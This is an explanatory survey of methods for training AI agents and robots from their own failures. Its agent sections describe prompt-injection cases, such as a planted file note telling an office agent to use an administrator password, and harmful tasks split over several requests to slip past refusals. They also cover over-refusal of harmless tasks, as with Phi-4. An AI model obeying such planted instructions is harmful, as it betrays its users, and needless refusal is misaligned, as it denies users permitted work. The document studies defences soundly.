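DAgger depends on an expert who knows what to do after the learner's mistake. Developers often have no such expert for agents' unsafe actions, but they may have a program that detects when a run went wrong. Several methods from 2026 therefore use the failed model to generate corrections, and use automatic checks to decide which ones it should be trained to imitate.

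### Turning a failed run into a training example

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, describe a method called FATE. Each round has five steps:

1. The model attempts a set of tasks. A verifier, which is mostly program code that inspects the simulated environment, scores each run from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusals, and valid use of tools.
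2. For each run that falls short on any score, the same model reads the task, the failed run and the verifier's feedback, and writes eight corrected runs.
3. The researchers reset the environment to its starting state, execute each repair and score it in the same way.
4. They drop repairs that miss a minimum score, and then any repair that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one.
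5. The model trains on the best surviving repairs by supervised fine-tuning, and then by reinforcement learning on newly sampled ones.

The improved model fails in different ways, so the next round begins by collecting new failures.

Suppose a copied file contains a planted note telling the office agent to open locked folders with the administrator's password, and the agent does so. The scores in this table are invented, but the minimums are FATE's for legitimate tasks under attack.

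| | Security | Usefulness | No needless refusal | Valid use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | none | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Failed run: uses the password | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Repair A: refuses the whole migration | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Repair B: copies the other folders and asks the locked folder's owner | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Repair A falls below two minimums, so the model trains on B. A third repair that matched B but left out one of the unlocked folders might score 0.7 on usefulness. It would pass every minimum, but B's higher usefulness score would still eliminate it.

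Security has no minimum of its own. A repair that used the password again should score badly on valid use of tools, but if that check missed the problem, only a comparison with other repairs could remove it. Among the repairs that survive step 4, FATE favours those with a high value of

score = Σ w_m z_m − λ × max over m of w_m(1 − z_m),

where the z_m are the four scores, the weights w_m are 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.20 in the order of the table, and λ sets the penalty for the largest shortfall. Repair B gets 0.92 − 0.06λ. A repair that used the password and scored 0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 would get 0.61 − 0.35λ, so B comes out ahead however large the penalty is. But if all eight repairs used the password and passed the minimums, the model would train on one of them.

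FATE also widens coverage only to a limited extent, because every repair restarts the task from the beginning. Repair B, for example, never uses the password, so the data still don't show what to do after it has been used. The training prompt does include the failed run, but as a text to correct, alongside the verifier's feedback. A deployed agent gets no such feedback, so the method relies on the agent applying what it learned from writing repairs when it acts without hints.

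### How much the filter contributes

What the agent learns largely carries over to new tasks. Yin and colleagues ran two rounds of their method with Qwen3-8B and tested it on tasks they had kept out of training. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the tool results of legitimate tasks, the attack success rate fell from 81.2% to 54.0%. The agent completed the user's task despite the attack 39.2% of the time, up from 13.2%. On AgentHarm, it complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. Its success on harmless tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

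However, more than half of the planted instructions still worked. Filtering the untrained agent's tools was almost as effective against them, with an attack success rate of 55.2%, but the agent then completed fewer of its tasks (31.2%).

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers trained the same model on other versions of the data:

| Training data | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance |
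|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Failed runs, copied as they are | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Own repairs, chosen for security only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Unfiltered repairs account for about 70% of the drop in attack success and 74% of the drop in harmful compliance. Apparently the model could already produce much of the correct behavior once it was shown its own failure. Choosing repairs for security alone made it nearly as safe as the full method but much less useful, so the other three scores mainly preserve usefulness. The figures are averages over three training runs with no measure of spread, so the gaps of one to three points could be due to chance.

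A model that can't write good repairs has less to learn from. The same method reduced attack success to 38.4% for Qwen3-32B but only to 71.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

### Getting the safe action from an easier question

An agent may fail because it doesn't recognise a harm, even though it would refuse a request that stated the harm plainly. Dai and colleagues use such refusals to correct failures in attacks that spread a harmful task over several requests. Suppose a user asks the office agent for a list of the legal department's files, and then asks it to delete each file on the list. The researchers save the agent's state after the last request. They also give the same model a single request that openly asks it to delete the legal department's files. If the model refuses, they use its refusal as the correct action for the saved state.

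This approach is called trajectory-conditioned action generation. The main model doesn't change. Before each action, a small trained add-on summarises the whole history in eight vectors, which go into the model's input and steer it towards stopping if the requests add up to something harmful. Training also includes 20 harmless examples on which the model should behave as it did before.

The researchers started with 55 file-system tasks and held out another 15, but 34 of the 55 contributed no safety examples. Running the 55 produced 78 saved states from 43 tasks, and 76 states remained after the researchers removed two in which the harm had already happened. Fewer tasks had usable one-turn versions. The researchers asked for eight answers to each of the 55, but only 28 tasks yielded a refusal that passed their checks. The final safety examples consisted of 36 states from 21 tasks.

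Even so, the agents learned a good deal from these few examples. In the eight tool settings not used in training, attacks succeeded at most 6.8% of the time, down from at least 41%. The agents refused none of 50 harmless tasks, though with so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6%.

With the add-on, no attack succeeded against Ministral-3-8B. This was the best result, but it may be partly because the model stopped too early. An average harmful task took 4.4 seconds and an average action took 4.31, so the model took about one action per harmful task, compared with about four for Qwen3.5-9B. The early requests in these attacks often look harmless, so Ministral may often have stopped before it had a good reason to. It still completed 54.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 56.7% without the add-on, so it had not started refusing everything.

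The training also helped less against a different hazard. For Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate fell from 62.2% to 5.5% for attacks spread over several requests, but only from 20.7% to 13.1% for AgentDojo's planted instructions.

When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own refusals and on those of stronger models, its own worked best. In a test with 30 harmful tasks, no attack succeeded after training on its own refusals, compared with one after training on refusals from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, four with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and eleven with Kimi-K2.5. Their explanation is that a small add-on can more easily steer a fixed model towards words it would naturally use. Repairs from a stronger model also did slightly worse than FATE's own repairs. But a model that learns only from its own outputs gets no examples of refusals it would never give, even to a plain request.

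### Comparing runs of the same task

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a written correction, only a signal of which of the model's own runs was better. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method that combines this kind of training with a fixed structure for each step. The agent writes a plan, may add an explicit safety check, and then either acts or refuses. It learns through training when a check is useful. To refuse, it makes a tool call that ends the run and gives a reason.

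During training, the agent attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares the runs in pairs. A run earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. Correct formatting adds to the reward, and long-winded turns reduce it. Agarwal and colleagues compare whole runs because a single score may not show when the harm happened. For example, an office agent that uses the password and then stops might get the same score as one that stops at the locked folder, but a judge comparing the runs can prefer the second.

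The models were trained on about 2,000 tasks and tested on other benchmarks. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent gets with AgentHarm's harmful tasks.

| Model | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Successful injections in the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
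| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Phi-4 had been refusing 43% of harmless tasks. Training corrected this but made the model less safe on both measures. The researchers present this as adapting to each model's main weakness, which is reasonable if usefulness and safety are both goals, but a developer who needed Phi-4 to resist attacks would be worse off.

The explicit check seems to matter only for some models. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks when trained with the check, but 59% when trained with only planning and refusal. Qwen3-4B became harder to attack even though it wrote a check on just 0.1% of its turns after training. Following the same steps can also help without any training. When GPT-5 was given the steps, its harm score fell from 0.11 to 0.06, but its refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from zero to 24%.

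Pairwise comparison shares a weakness with FATE's filter, because it ranks runs against each other and not against a fixed standard. If the office agent used the password in all four attempts, the judge might prefer the run in which the agent told the user, and training would make runs like that more likely. If the agent would ask the folder's owner in only one of 100 attempts, about 4% of groups of four would include such a run.

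### Guidance on every token

On-policy distillation can correct an unsafe response as the learner writes it, because the teacher scores every token. Three studies have applied it to safety, but all test chat or reasoning models that answer requests without tools.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy and off-policy training from the same teacher. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten much of its pretraining text to make it safer, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the responses and the teacher corrected its token probabilities. In the off-policy version, the teacher wrote the responses as well as correcting the student's probabilities.

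Both students looked safe at first, complying with 0.16% and 0.31% of harmful requests. The researchers then trained both further on harmless school maths problems, which often weakens a model's safety. Afterwards, the on-policy student complied with 5.16% of harmful requests and the off-policy student with 15.47%. A student that had ordinary safety training and no distillation reached 14.16%.

Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because a safe teacher's responses rarely contain the start of an unsafe one. As evidence, they report that on-policy training lowered the probability of a harmful word much more at places where the original model would have written it. But the two versions also used opposite forms of the KL divergence, which may explain part of the gap. The on-policy student's advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when at least 20% of the later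 training examples were harmful.

The teacher's help becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) study reasoning models that act as their own teachers. The teacher is a copy of the model with private instructions to refuse harmful requests. They let the student write the first part of a response, had the teacher finish it, and measured how often a judge rated the result safe, which they call the teacher rescue rate. Early in training, this rate was already below 75% when the student had written 256 tokens.

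Some of this decline may be unavoidable. The judge rates the combined text, so if the student has already written out harmful instructions, no ending can make the whole response safe. Similarly, an agent can't recover a file it has deleted if there is no backup. The teacher may still give the best available advice at that point, even though the response counts as a failure.

Liu and colleagues limit the student's responses to lengths at which the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them, and raise the limit as training makes the student's openings safer. The limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens by step 50. With fixed limits, a 1.7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 80.3% of harmful requests at 32 tokens, 85.1% at 512 and 82.8% at 1,024. With the moving limit, it did so for 86.1%. When they also trained only on tokens that mark a turn towards caution or refusal, about seven per response,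 this rose to 91.2%.

For an agent, such a limit would have the same drawback as stopping a run at its first mistake, because the data would contain little of what happens after a mistake. By the time the limit reached step 41, the office agent might rarely use the password at step 40, so there would be few examples of the states that follow.

A teacher can also be too cautious from the first word. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that reads images and text, and gave its teacher copy a written set of safety principles. The trained model's answers won 64.5% of comparisons with the original model's on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change. Its answers had become shorter and more formulaic. To address this, the researchers train the teacher on a mixture of safe and informative answers before it guides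 the student.

### Which failures stay outside the data

Developers often argue that a model's own failures are the right training data because they show what that model gets wrong. Yin and colleagues, for example, say that same-model repairs keep the supervision aligned with the agent's own failure distribution. But a failure has to pass several stages before it becomes a training example:

share of failure g in the data ∝ how often g happens in training runs × P(the verifier flags g) × P(some repair of g passes).

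Suppose two kinds of failure are equally common. The verifier flags 90% of the first kind, and the model can repair 80% of the flagged cases. For the second kind, these figures are 10% and 30%. The data will then contain 24 times as many examples of the first kind as of the second (0.72 against 0.03).

As with DAgger, rare failures may not occur in training at all, and writing more repairs for each failure would not change this.

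A failure the verifier doesn't detect can be worse than one missing from the training data. AgentDojo's check tests for the outcome the attacker wanted. If the office agent ignored the planted note but read through a colleague's private letters while looking for another way into the folder, the run could still get full marks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that subtle unsafe behaviour missed by the verifier may pass into the selected repairs. Training would then make that behaviour more common.

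Developers can make some rare failures more frequent by planting hazards in tasks. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Task Completion* for an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. They added deceptive pop-ups, fake login pages or exposed passwords to tasks with checkable solutions, leaving a safe way to finish each one. They used these tasks to build demonstrations of avoiding the hazard and continuing the task, and added demonstrations of refusing harmful requests. After training on these demonstrations and on ordinary tasks, the agent avoided 66.3% of attacks on a separate benchmark. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone raised its success on those tasks from 49.7% to 54.2%, while its attack avoidance fell only slightly, to 64.3%.

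The same planted hazards could supply failures for a method like FATE, as long as someone thinks of each hazard and writes a check for it. The design of the check also determines whether recovery counts. Kang and colleagues test for harm after every step and mark a run as unsafe once the agent triggers a hazard, even if it later restores everything. This stops an agent from hiding harm by cleaning up, but it also gives no credit for an honest recovery, like the filter in *AgentDoG 1.5*.

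## How can robot demonstrations include danger without causing accidents?

A robot that learns from its own mistakes can cause real accidents. Developers can avoid many of them by disturbing the expert's actions while the expert records demonstrations. The expert then has to correct small errors, so the data include recoveries before the robot has acted on its own.

### Noise in the expert's movements

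*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random error to the expert's movements as the robot carries them out, but records only the movements the expert chose. If the error pushes a mug towards a wine glass, the next recorded action is the expert's move away from the glass.

The noise should resemble the errors that the learner will make. DART therefore trains a first learner on a few demonstrations and compares its actions with the expert's:

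Σ = average over steps of (a_learner − a_expert)(a_learner − a_expert)ᵀ.

This matrix describes the size and direction of the learner's errors. DART scales it up to match the total error the developers expect from the final learner, draws noise from a bell curve with that spread, and records more demonstrations.

Laskey and colleagues prove that the learner's total imitation error on its own runs differs from its error on the noisy demonstrations by at most

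T × √(KL / 2),

where KL is the divergence between the learner's runs and the noisy expert's runs, and each step's error is at most 1. If the expert is deterministic and acts without noise, a single possible disagreement makes KL infinite. With noise, every movement has some probability, so KL can be finite (for continuous movements, the learner must also act slightly at random). But finite doesn't mean small. If each of 50 steps adds 0.01 to KL, the limit is 25, half of the largest possible error.

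In simulation, a walking humanoid trained with DART did about as well as one trained with DAgger. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the learners acting during DAgger's training earned over 80% less than the expert. On a real robot, that difference could mean many fewer falls.

Four people also used DART to teach a real robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions. The robot succeeded 49% of the time without noise, 79% with noise set to three times the first learner's measured error, and 72% with noise set to six times that error. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher noise level may have been too much for the people steering the robot.

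Adding the noise after recording can spare people this difficulty. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) estimate the learner's likely errors from the spread of its predictions and from simulated runs. They then generate disturbed states near the recorded path, along with movements that lead back to it. In simulation, this worked as well as the best noise level found by trying several. Their expert was a planning program, though, so the tests don't show how much effort the method would save a person.

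### When noise or chunking is enough

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, asked when simple changes like these prevent the exponential growth in error that can affect robots. For noise, they prove that

distance between the learner's and expert's runs ≤ K × T × E / σ².

Both the distance and E, the learner's error on the demonstrations, are sums of squares over the run. σ is the size of the noise, and K depends on the robot and the task but not on T. For a given E, going from 100 steps to 200 doubles this limit, whereas the same increase multiplied the error by about 130 in the earlier example of exponential growth.

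The robot may be unstable by itself, but the expert must keep it stable, as a person might steady a tray on one finger after a nudge. The expert's policy and the robot's motion must also change smoothly from state to state, and the noise must stay below a limit that depends on this smoothness. Contact between objects is rarely smooth, since moving a mug by a millimetre can change whether it touches a glass.

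Random noise is enough under these conditions because the learner's errors affect the robot through the same motors as the noise. The noise therefore spreads the recorded states most in the directions where the learner's errors would grow fastest. One round of recording can be enough, without running the learner and returning to the expert. In simulated running and walking tasks, this approach matched or beat DAgger and DART.

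The dataset must record the expert's intended actions, because a learner that copied the noisy actions did very badly in one of these tasks. About half of the runs should have no noise, because noise slightly shifts the robot's average path, and a learner trained only on shifted paths may be inaccurate on the normal one.

Action chunking changes how the robot acts without changing the demonstrations. The policy predicts several movements at once, and the robot carries them out before observing again. This can help because an imperfect policy that reacts frequently can make small errors grow. If the robot is stable on its own, those errors shrink while it carries out the chunk. For example, if a deviation shrinks by 20% at each step, a shift of 1 cm falls to about 1 mm after ten steps.

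Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the learner's distance from the expert's run is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy would be stable if the robot moved as the policy implicitly predicts. Many robot arms nearly meet the stability condition because a low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards its commanded position. Chunking failed badly for a simulated running robot that lacked this stability.

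Chunking doesn't widen coverage, and it can delay a response to danger. If a mug starts to slip just after the robot has looked, the robot finishes its current chunk of actions before it can react.

Noise widens coverage, but perhaps not far enough to reach the hazard. Suppose an operator carries a mug along a path 20 cm from a glass, and the sideways shifts from the noise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The mug will reach the glass in only about one in 32,000 recorded states. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee limits the learner's average distance from the expert's run, but it does not ensure that the data include escapes from near-collisions.

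### Choosing the most dangerous push

*SAFE-GIL* replaces random noise with the disturbance that pushes the robot most directly towards harm. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) extends this method to more complex robots and calls the extension MPC-SafeGIL.

The designer first defines a failure set, the states that count as harm. For a robot among obstacles, let l(x) be its distance from the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside one. The failure set is then every state x with l(x) ≤ 0. To find the most dangerous push, both methods imagine a contest between a controller that chooses u and an opponent that chooses a disturbance d:

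max over u, min over d of the smallest future l(x_k),

where x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k + d_k), |u_k| ≤ ū and |d_k| ≤ d̄.

The function f gives the next state, and ū and d̄ are the largest control and disturbance allowed. The controller tries to maximize the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle, and the opponent tries to minimize it. If the resulting value is zero or less, the opponent can force a collision whatever the controller does.

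SAFE-GIL usually solves this problem on a grid of all possible states, which becomes impractical when describing a state takes more than five or six numbers. MPC-SafeGIL reduces the contest to one player. Only the sum w = u + d affects the robot, and the controller can always cancel the disturbance and have ū − d̄ of its control left over. It is therefore enough to find the safest w within

|w| ≤ ū − d̄.

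The worst disturbance is then a full-strength push opposite to the safest w: −d̄ if w is positive and +d̄ if it is negative. The proof assumes that the robot's motion depends linearly on the control, which is often approximately true over short steps. In practice, the method simulates hundreds of random action sequences and averages a few of those that stay furthest from the obstacles.

Each demonstration then goes as follows:

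1. The robot starts in a random position.
2. At each step, the method draws d̄ at random between zero and a chosen maximum, and computes the worst disturbance of that size.
3. The dataset records the robot's state and the action the expert wants to take.
4. The robot carries out that action plus the disturbance, and the expert continues from wherever it ends up.

Drawing a new limit each time produces a range of near-misses and avoids pushing at full strength throughout the run. The learner then trains on the recorded pairs by ordinary behaviour cloning.

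For example, a robot is driving at 1 metre per second, with an obstacle ahead and slightly to its right. It can turn at up to 1 radian per second in either direction, and left is positive. The safest movement is to the left, so the disturbance pushes the robot to the right. If the limit drawn is 0.5, the disturbance is −0.5. The expert steers left at 0.3, and the dataset records 0.3, but the robot turns right at 0.2. A few steps later it is closer to the obstacle, and the expert steers left at 0.9. With the same disturbance, the robot turns left at 0.4 and avoids the obstacle. The dataset records the 0.9 in a state that a careful expert would not normally reach.

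### Fewer collisions, with some loss of performance

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk past obstacles to a goal. The disturbance could reach 70% of the largest command. After 80 demonstrations, the learner collided in about 25% of runs in a new layout, which is still far from safe, but it collided less often than a learner trained by plain behaviour cloning at every dataset size they tried.

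Stronger disturbances reduced collisions in a separate comparison, where the collision rate was 37% with a disturbance limit of 30%, 34% with a limit of 50%, and 19% with a limit of 70%. The main test also used the 70% limit but had a different collision rate, probably because the two tests used different numbers of demonstrations. Random noise did not make the four-legged robot safer, and DART helped less than the adversarial disturbance.

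In a simulated racing car, by contrast, every kind of noise reduced collisions, though MPC-SafeGIL still did best. DAgger did worse there than plain behaviour cloning because the scripted expert's recommended actions were poor in unusual positions. Disturbing the expert leaves it in control throughout, which may help it stay in situations it can handle.

Qiu and colleagues recorded demonstrations for a small quadrotor in simulation, then tested the learner on real hardware. The learner trained with disturbances completed 73% of simulated flights and 9 of 12 real ones, compared with 41% and 3 of 12 for a learner trained without them. The latter often backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even when a clear opening appeared. Its demonstrations contained little backward flight, and so few examples of how to start forward again. Some of its failures may have been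 harmless, since a flight that never reached the far end also counted as a failure.

In an earlier test of SAFE-GIL, a person flew the real quadrotor while the method disturbed it. The learner then had no collisions in 20 flights across four obstacle layouts, whereas plain behaviour cloning had 11. The learner needed only a few demonstrations, which is encouraging for recording near-misses on real hardware.

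Demonstrations that make a robot safer can also make it worse at its ordinary task. When SAFE-GIL raised the maximum disturbance in a simulated aircraft-taxiing task from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of runs that left the runway fell from 66% to 11%. In the runs that stayed on the runway, the mean squared distance from the centre line rose from 9.5 to 14.1. With a fixed number of demonstrations, including more near-misses leaves fewer examples of normal operation.

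### Making the demonstrations in simulation

If a simulator can also produce the demonstrations, collecting them puts no real object at risk. In *ESCAPE*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to reach into shelves, boxes and cages. They chose targets close to obstacles, rejecting any that were too far away to be difficult or too close to leave clearance. A planning program that knew the exact layout then generated over 100,000 collision-free trajectories, while the learner had to rely on depth sensors mounted on the arm.

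Next, they ran the learner in simulation to find where it collided. They restarted it either 15 or 20 steps before a collision or from the beginning of the run, and had the planner demonstrate a safe path from there. This raised success on hard tasks from 63.8% to 76.2%. Always restarting from the beginning raised it to only 67.9%, so demonstrations that began near the danger accounted for much of the gain.

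On a real arm, the final policy succeeded in 84 of 92 trials without any real-world training. Visible movement of an object counted as a failure in these trials. The simulated tests were less strict. They registered a collision only when it stopped the arm from reaching its next commanded position, so they might have missed a light touch that tipped over a glass. Training also penalised predicted collisions directly, so the data alone doesn't explain the final result.

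*Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents PGDG, a method that can start from a single human demonstration. PGDG generates many variations of the demonstrated movements and runs each in a physics simulator. It keeps the runs that complete the task and favours those that stray a moderate distance from the original before recovering. It then removes near-duplicates and uses the selected runs to guide the next round. After the last round, it replaces the actions at the riskiest states with short corrections and simulates each one to the end of the task to check that it works.

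The baseline was data that moved the same demonstration to new object positions without generating recoveries. For flipping a large cardboard box with two arms, PGDG raised success from 38% to 93% in simulation and from 35% to 82% on the real robot. PGDG's data also raised the average success of Nvidia's GR00T, a general robot model, from 46% to 77% over four tasks. Adding trajectories without removing near-duplicates did not reliably help.

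Every recovery that PGDG keeps is physically possible in the simulator, but not necessarily safe. The success test for the box checks only its final angle, so a recovery could pass even if it crushed the box or swept an arm through the space where someone was standing.

### Unlisted harms and impossible recoveries

SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL define harm separately from task success, but they can push the robot only towards harms that someone has listed in a failure set. If the failure set for clearing a table includes a mug falling off the edge but not a mug hitting the wine glass, the method will bring the mug close to falling but may never bring it near the glass. The adversary that Ciftci and colleagues use to find critical states needs no failure set, but it searches only for task failures.

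The expert must also be able to recover. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second and turns at up to 1 radian per second has a tightest turning radius of 1 metre. If it is heading straight at a wide wall 0.8 metres away, no expert can turn it in time. If a disturbance can cancel half of its turning speed, it needs 2 metres. Pushing the robot to where the expert can no longer recover risks a real crash and records nothing useful about recovery.

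In SAFE-GIL, disturbances of 20–30% of the control range usually gave the best balance between safety and performance. SAFE-GIL suggests that a safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous commands, could step in during recording if the expert can't recover. A human expert would probably need gentler disturbances than a planning program that reacts at every step.

Errors in the simulator matter less if it only chooses the disturbance. In the human-flown quadrotor test, SAFE-GIL used a model that ignored the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. In one layout, the quadrotor still collided in 40% of runs when a safety filter relied on the same model during flight, while SAFE-GIL's learner had no collisions. A poor model may choose the disturbance badly, but the recorded corrections come from a person flying the real aircraft.

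PGDG is more exposed to such errors because it relies on its simulator to test which recoveries work. Unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure on the real robot. Dai and colleagues attribute it mostly to friction and to the box, which was rigid in simulation but bent and compressed in reality. If a simulator overestimated a gripper's hold on a mug, a way of regripping it that worked in simulation could drop a real mug. ESCAPE has a related problem with its sensors, which can misread transparent surfaces such as a wine glass.

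Even a perfect simulator would help only with the situations its developers chose to keep. PGDG discards every run that doesn't complete the task, and ESCAPE's corrections begin before the collision, so neither method would add a run in which the robot broke a glass and then stopped safely.

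## What do robots learn from corrections and violations in their own runs?

Disturbing an expert only approximates the mistakes a learning robot will make. Developers can see the robot's actual mistakes by letting it act for itself, if they accept that some will happen. A person can then take over and show the robot what to do, or a program can penalise it for each unsafe event.

### When a person takes over

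DAgger needs the expert's action for every state the learner visits. A planning program can supply these actions, but a person can't easily say, many times a second, how they would move an arm that is moving by itself. In human-gated DAgger, the person instead watches the run and takes over when it looks bad. The training data then includes the person's movements but usually not the robot's movements before the takeover.

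The new data therefore depend on what the person notices:

share of takeovers that begin in state s ∝ d_learner(s) × P(the person takes over | s).

Suppose a robot arm moves a mug too close to a wine glass as often as it grips the mug too weakly. If a human supervisor takes over in 90% of the close approaches but only 5% of the weak grips, the data will contain 18 times as many examples of close approaches as of weak grips. A weak grip can look firm until the mug slips, and a dropped mug falls 10 cm in about 0.14 seconds, faster than a person can react.

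A careful supervisor steps in before an accident, so the data contain near-misses but don't show what to do after, for example, a glass has broken. A supervisor whose job is to help the robot finish its task may not interrupt a run that is going well but passes a centimetre from the glass. Somebody also has to watch every run, unless the robot can tell when to ask for help.

### Going back before going forward

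People who take over tend to push the task forward from wherever the robot got stuck. In a simulated assembly task, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, found that ordinary takeovers contained three to ten times as many frames of forward progress as frames of moving back to an earlier position, and moving back became rarer in later rounds. Moving back is also rare in ordinary demonstrations. Only 3.68% of runs in a 1% sample of the DROID dataset included any such recovery.

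RaC requires the person correcting the robot to first return it to a familiar state and then complete the current stage of the task, after which the run ends. For example, if a hanger misses a shirt's collar, the person backs it away to a position that is common in the demonstrations, then inserts it again. A heat map over the camera picture marks where the grippers went most often in the original demonstrations. Ending the run after that stage avoids recording later stages from states that the person and robot produced together, which the robot might not reach alone.

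Hu and colleagues argue that going back is easier to learn than succeeding, because many earlier positions will do but only a few final ones will. Suppose a task has five stages and each attempt at a stage succeeds 60% of the time. A robot that can't recover finishes 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of its runs. If it recovers from 90% of failed attempts and can keep trying, it gets through each stage with probability

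0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.94,

and finishes about 72% of its runs.

The robot that retries also makes more failed attempts, about 2.8 per run compared with 0.9. If one failed attempt in 100 breaks a glass, it breaks about three times as many glasses per run but about a third as many per finished task.

With five hours of data, including the original demonstrations, a two-armed robot trained with RaC hung up a shirt in 47 of 60 trials (78.3%). An uncut video on the *RaC* project page shows 48 successes in 60 trials. Earlier projects with other robots reached 75% with about 89 hours of full demonstrations and roughly 64% with 116 hours. Sixty trials are too few to distinguish 78% from 75%, so the improvement is that RaC needed less data.

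The comparison within the same laboratory is fairer and shows a smaller saving. Hu and colleagues found that full demonstrations needed at least twice as much data as RaC to reach the same performance at hanging shirts, with human-gated DAgger in between. They made no such comparison for the other two real-world tasks, sealing an airtight lid and packing a burger into a takeaway box, because collecting enough full demonstrations would have taken too many resources. RaC reached the best results known for tasks of similar difficulty after ten rounds of data collection for the lid and nine for the box.

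All these results measure task success. A trial ended at the first failure the robot couldn't recover from, whether it had dropped the hanger or torn the shirt. In the simulated task, a robot trained on full demonstrations once kept pressing with excessive force until a part went in, and this counted as a success. RaC's first rule assumes there is a familiar state to return to, which isn't true after permanent harm.

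### Do long action sequences limit compounding error?

Action chunking means carrying out a sequence of movements before looking again. A common explanation for why it helps is that looking less often gives errors fewer chances to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* uses corrections to test this explanation on a simulated robot that screws a leg into a table. If the explanation is right, training on corrections from the robot's own failures should help most when the robot looks after every movement, and long sequences should lose their advantage.

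The researchers trained robots on 200 demonstrations from each of two scripted experts. One expert chose its movements using only the two most recent states, which the robot could also see. The other had hidden habits, such as pausing for a preset number of steps. For each of five sequence lengths, the researchers ran the robot, marked when each failed run went wrong, reset the simulator to that moment and recorded the expert's correction. They did this for three rounds of 40 corrections each.

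The corrections made little difference to which sequence length worked best. The best length became slightly shorter with the expert that used only information visible to the robot, and did not change noticeably with the other expert. The choice of expert mattered more. When the robot could see everything the expert used, it did best by looking again after every movement. Compounding error had a clear effect only with 100 demonstrations, when even this robot did best with sequences of four movements.

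When the expert had hidden habits, corrections fixed problems such as missed insertions, but the robot still sometimes lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. It saw only two frames, so it couldn't tell how long it had been doing this, and the corrections contained the same hidden habits as the demonstrations. Wider coverage doesn't help a learner that lacks the information the expert's choices depend on.

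A longer memory did help. With 1,000 demonstrations, robots that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four movements at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of runs. The best robot with two frames carried out six movements at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. For a real robot that had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle, the best sequence length fell from eight movements to two when the robot saw eight frames instead of two.

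These results are encouraging for safety, because a robot that looks more often can respond sooner to a slipping mug. But the study measured only task success and tested corrections on a single simulated task. The 120 corrections per robot may also have been too few to remove most of the compounding error.

### Should collisions go into the data?

A collision shows where danger lies, but behaviour cloning on the run that led to it would teach the robot to collide. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, therefore used collisions only to train a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow an action. The robot copied actions only from successful runs, each with a weight of

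exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)],

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and V(s) is the estimated value of the state itself. Suppose two successful runs pass a table, one close to it and one further away, and collisions have taught the value estimate that the close path is risky. If the difference Q − V is −1 for the close path and +1 for the wide one, training gives the wide path about 7.4 times as much weight.

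The method reduces the influence of risky actions in successful runs, but it doesn't add a safe action for states that only the collision runs reached.

In three simulated rooms, the robot reached its goal in 85.3% of runs and collided in 10.9%, compared with 82.2% and 13.1% with behaviour cloning. In the hardest room, the collision rate fell from 30.67% to 25.33%. Each room had only 50 routes, each repeated three times, so either difference in collisions could be due to chance.

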